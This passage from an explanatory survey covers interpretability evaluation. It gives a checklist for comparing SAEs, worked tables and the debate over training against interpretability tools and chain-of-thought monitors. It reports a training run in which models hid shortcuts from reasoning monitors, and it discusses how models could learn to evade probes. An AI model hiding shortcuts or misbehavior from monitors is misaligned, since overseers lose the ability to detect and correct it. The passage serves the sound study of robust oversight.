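The last two columns are the best evidence, because they don't depend on deleting words. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, planted text that revealed the new label and retrained the model, so they knew which words the model had to use. The figures are the share of top-ranked words that were planted. The search did best on sentences planted in only one class and was close behind the leaders on word swaps. Zhou and Shah also added noise to the rankings to check whether the search had exploited quirks of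 the model. Its scores fell slightly faster than other methods' on some measures, but it kept its lead on the measures where it had started ahead.

These results are compatible because the two studies optimized different things. Zhou and Shah changed the explanation, which can only be an ordering of the words, and left the model alone. Hsia and colleagues instead changed how the model responds to fragments that readers never see, while the explanation stayed the same. Explanation regularizers also change the model, so the result from Hsia and colleagues is the more relevant warning for them. It shows that a model can score high without better explanations, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model. Zhou and Shah's more reassuring result also comes from a single kind of task with short texts.

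Google reported a case in which ordinary training did make a measure misleading. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Training on written reasoning may not always do this much damage. OpenAI found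 that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

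## How to compare models or train for interpretability with several checks

The steps below help a researcher decide what to claim when comparing two dictionaries on several scores. The early steps come before the researcher sees the scores, because someone who makes those choices afterward can make them in favor of a preferred result.

1. Name the use. Someone who wants to correct facts in a model needs latents that change one fact at a time. Someone searching for unknown flaws needs a dictionary that leaves little out.
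2. Fix the unit and how finely to divide concepts. In "Socrates is human", the word "Socrates" could matter to a model as a name, as the subject of a premise or just as a capitalized word. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses a similar example to argue that words are poor units for explaining language models. Monosemanticity scores also depend on the test text, the model that writes descriptions and the judge, so record all three.
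3. Choose one measure for each property that matters, and fix its settings. Chanin argues that a good measure should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable. SCR does not, so a researcher who chooses the number of ablated latents afterwards may also be choosing the winner.
4. Run controls. Score a random SAE, an SAE with shuffled directions and a simple method that uses no SAE. Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. He also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that ordinary logistic regression beat probes built on SAE latents.
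5. Repeat the scoring and the training with different random seeds. Rescoring reveals noise in the measure, and retraining reveals luck in training. Another study by Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30 percent of latents recur when the same SAE is trained again, so claims about a single latent need this check most.
6. Test on inputs that nobody used to fit the explanation, including kinds that were missing. Drori's pronoun circuits seemed to work until both names in a sentence had the same gender.
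7. Account for what the explanation leaves out. For an SAE, report the variation it fails to reproduce. For a circuit, ablate random or adversarially chosen parts of the remainder as well as all of it at once.
8. Report a profile that gives every score with its control and its smallest reliable difference, including the scores that went the wrong way.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a team wants to correct facts in Gemma 2 2B by editing latents. It has two SAEs, P and Q, for the same layer, with the same width and L0. Chanin measured P's scores below on a public SAE, and Q's are invented. The last column comes from scoring one SAE five times.

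| Measure | P | Q | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.850 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of both halves | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.640 | 0.036 | 0.075 |

The gap in automated interpretability is too small to show which SAE is better on that measure. It doesn't show that the two are equal either, since Q could be better by as much as 0.027 or worse by as much as 0.005. If the team scored each SAE three times, the threshold would fall to about 0.009, and a gap of 0.011 between the averages would exceed it.

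RAVEL, which serves here as the faithfulness measure, does separate them. The data permit a claim like this:

> On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, editing facts through P's latents works better than editing them through Q's (RAVEL 0.706 against 0.690, smallest reliable difference 0.004). A single run of automated interpretability did not distinguish P from Q. Each SAE comes from one training run, so this result compares P and Q, not the methods that produced them.

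The data don't establish that P is more interpretable than Q, or why P does better. The third row has the largest difference in the table but also the most noise, so the team can't tell whether P changes the intended fact more often or disturbs other facts less. The team should also report loss recovered, which correlates closely with RAVEL scores across SAEs. If P reconstructs the layer better, the RAVEL gap may reflect only that, although this may not matter to someone who only wants to edit facts.

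Showing that one method is better than another requires several SAEs from each. If two methods were equally good, all three SAEs from one would outscore all three from the other by chance one time in ten. With four from each, this would happen one time in 35. The choice of measure also matters. In Chanin's retraining test, the averaged RAVEL score separated similar SAEs, but the half of that score in the third row gave a different winner each time.

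### Keeping a measure out of training

A team that trains for interpretability needs at least three measures. It uses one in the loss, another to choose checkpoints and settings, and a third to support its final claim. For example, a team that trains a dictionary for high fuzzing scores could choose checkpoints using intruder detection by a language model and save intruder detection by people for the final evaluation. A transcoder trained with Jacobian matching likewise needs a faithfulness check that doesn't use the Jacobian.

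*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses an example from AI alignment to show why it matters whether a test is used for training or only for validation. Suppose 10 percent of training methods produce an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend), and 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass a test. If developers train models normally and discard those that fail, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If they instead put the test into the loss, and a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to pass it, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is only about 10 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a test for monosemantic or faithful dictionaries.

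A second test would raise the 50 percent to 90 if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would leave it at 50 if it made the same errors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) makes the related point that a measure can be more or less held out, depending on how much its failures overlap with those of the measures used in training. For example, detection scores from the same judge on the same passages would be a poor check on a dictionary trained on fuzzing.

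Here is what divergence might look like, with invented scores for four checkpoints. Suppose the smallest reliable difference in intruder detection is 0.03.

| Checkpoint | Fuzzing (in the loss) | Intruder detection (not in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| First | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Both scores improve up to the first checkpoint. At the second, the fuzzing score keeps rising, but the gain in intruder detection is within the noise. At the third, intruder detection falls well below its best score. A plateau is ambiguous because intruder detection may have reached its ceiling, but a reliable fall is a clear warning. Measures diverged in this way in the small training run that Google described, which produced fewer mentions of shortcuts but more signs of them.

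A reasonable rule, fixed before training, is to stop when the second measure falls reliably below its best score or goes two checkpoints without a reliable gain. The team then returns to the earliest checkpoint whose score is within noise of the best, which here is the first checkpoint. Because the team used intruder detection to choose this model, the model's score on it is probably a little inflated, so the final claim needs a third measure.

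Checking the third measure repeatedly makes it less reliable. One reason is that people use each result to decide what to try next, so they start optimizing the measure by hand. MacDermott accepts that this can overfit a held-out test, though he thinks the problem is much smaller than with gradient training.

A pass after many failures is also weaker evidence, even if nobody changes anything in response. MacDermott's 50 percent assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, objects that attempts by the same people share ideas and assumptions, so each failure should make success seem less likely for the rest. Suppose there is an even chance that 20 percent of a team's methods work and an even chance that none do. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50 percent chance that the method works. After ten failures,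 it is more likely that none work, and a pass on the eleventh attempt means only a 19 percent chance. A team should therefore report how many times it checked the final measure. If it revises a model after a bad final result, it needs a new final measure.

The separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed models' written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) to a training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Another affected a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Planning to hold something out is therefore not enough, and someone has to check what information reaches the loss.

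### Whether to use interpretability tools in training at all

If training on a score produces a misleading dictionary, researchers can discard it and train another. Training the model itself on signals from its internals is riskier because it could change what every later tool finds. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade that monitor, and the dispute is mainly about whether developers would still have another check they could trust.

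In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wants developers to train only on a model's final output. He would never train on how the model reached that output, or on the tools that analyze this process, because developers rely on both to find out that a model is misbehaving. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's head, Amodei (2025), gives the hopeful version of this plan. It compares interpretability to an MRI that a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and then repeats to check on treatment. The second scan is useful only if the treatment affected the disease and not just the scan.

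In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues for finding out which uses of model internals in training are safe. He worries more about training against a probe that developers retrain every 100 steps than about training against a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, a new probe would probably still work, but training against a repeatedly retrained probe could remove every form of the information that a probe can read. He worries less about uses unrelated to safety, such as teaching a model to write tidier code. He also doubts that interpretability is a good enough test yet for developers to rely on, which weakens the case for protecting it.

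Bronson Schoen's reply to Nanda, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that internals might be special because they are the last place to check. Developers who train on behavior can still check the written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check the internals. If they then train on the internals and stop seeing problems, the model may have learned to hide them there. Nanda answered that developers can check internals in many ways, and that a nonlinear probe may still work after a linear one has failed. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

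Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs and transcoders, during training, and saving more compute-intensive ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for testing. The company, which develops interpretability methods, reports training a model to hallucinate less by rewarding it according to a probe on a frozen copy of the model. The trained model can't raise this reward just by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never reads them during training. The probe could still detect hallucinations when the researchers later applied it to the trained model.

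That result is encouraging, but it covers only one behavior, and the model could still learn to write text that fools the probe. Goodfire also concedes that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. It calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical until people have tested them extensively.

Other positions fall between these. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) calls training on interpretability the most promising path to alignment, but warns that some versions would destroy the ability to interpret a model without any lasting gain. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward version for language models. It defends a different design, in which the tool reads a model's beliefs but the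 resulting reward directly changes only its desires, so no gradient would push the beliefs into a form the tool can't read. Byrnes later added that the reward could still reinforce a deceptive plan if the system happened to find one the tool missed.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that neither side can be right in every case. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of a good model after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})} \times \text{odds before the test}.$$

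Training on the test usually lowers the first factor but may raise the second. In MacDermott's example, holding the test out gives odds of $9 \times \tfrac19 = 1$ that a model that passes is good, or a 50 percent chance. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass but also raises the share of good models from 10 to 60 percent. The test no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, but a model that passes now has a 60 percent chance of being good. If the share rises only to 30 percent, holding the test out is better.

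The test can't show which of these happened, because every model passes in both cases. Finding out requires another test that training has not compromised, so even someone who wants to train on interpretability tools has a reason to keep some out of training. To learn how feasible this is, Nanda proposes training a model against a frozen probe, then checking whether a newly trained probe still works and whether quite different tools do.
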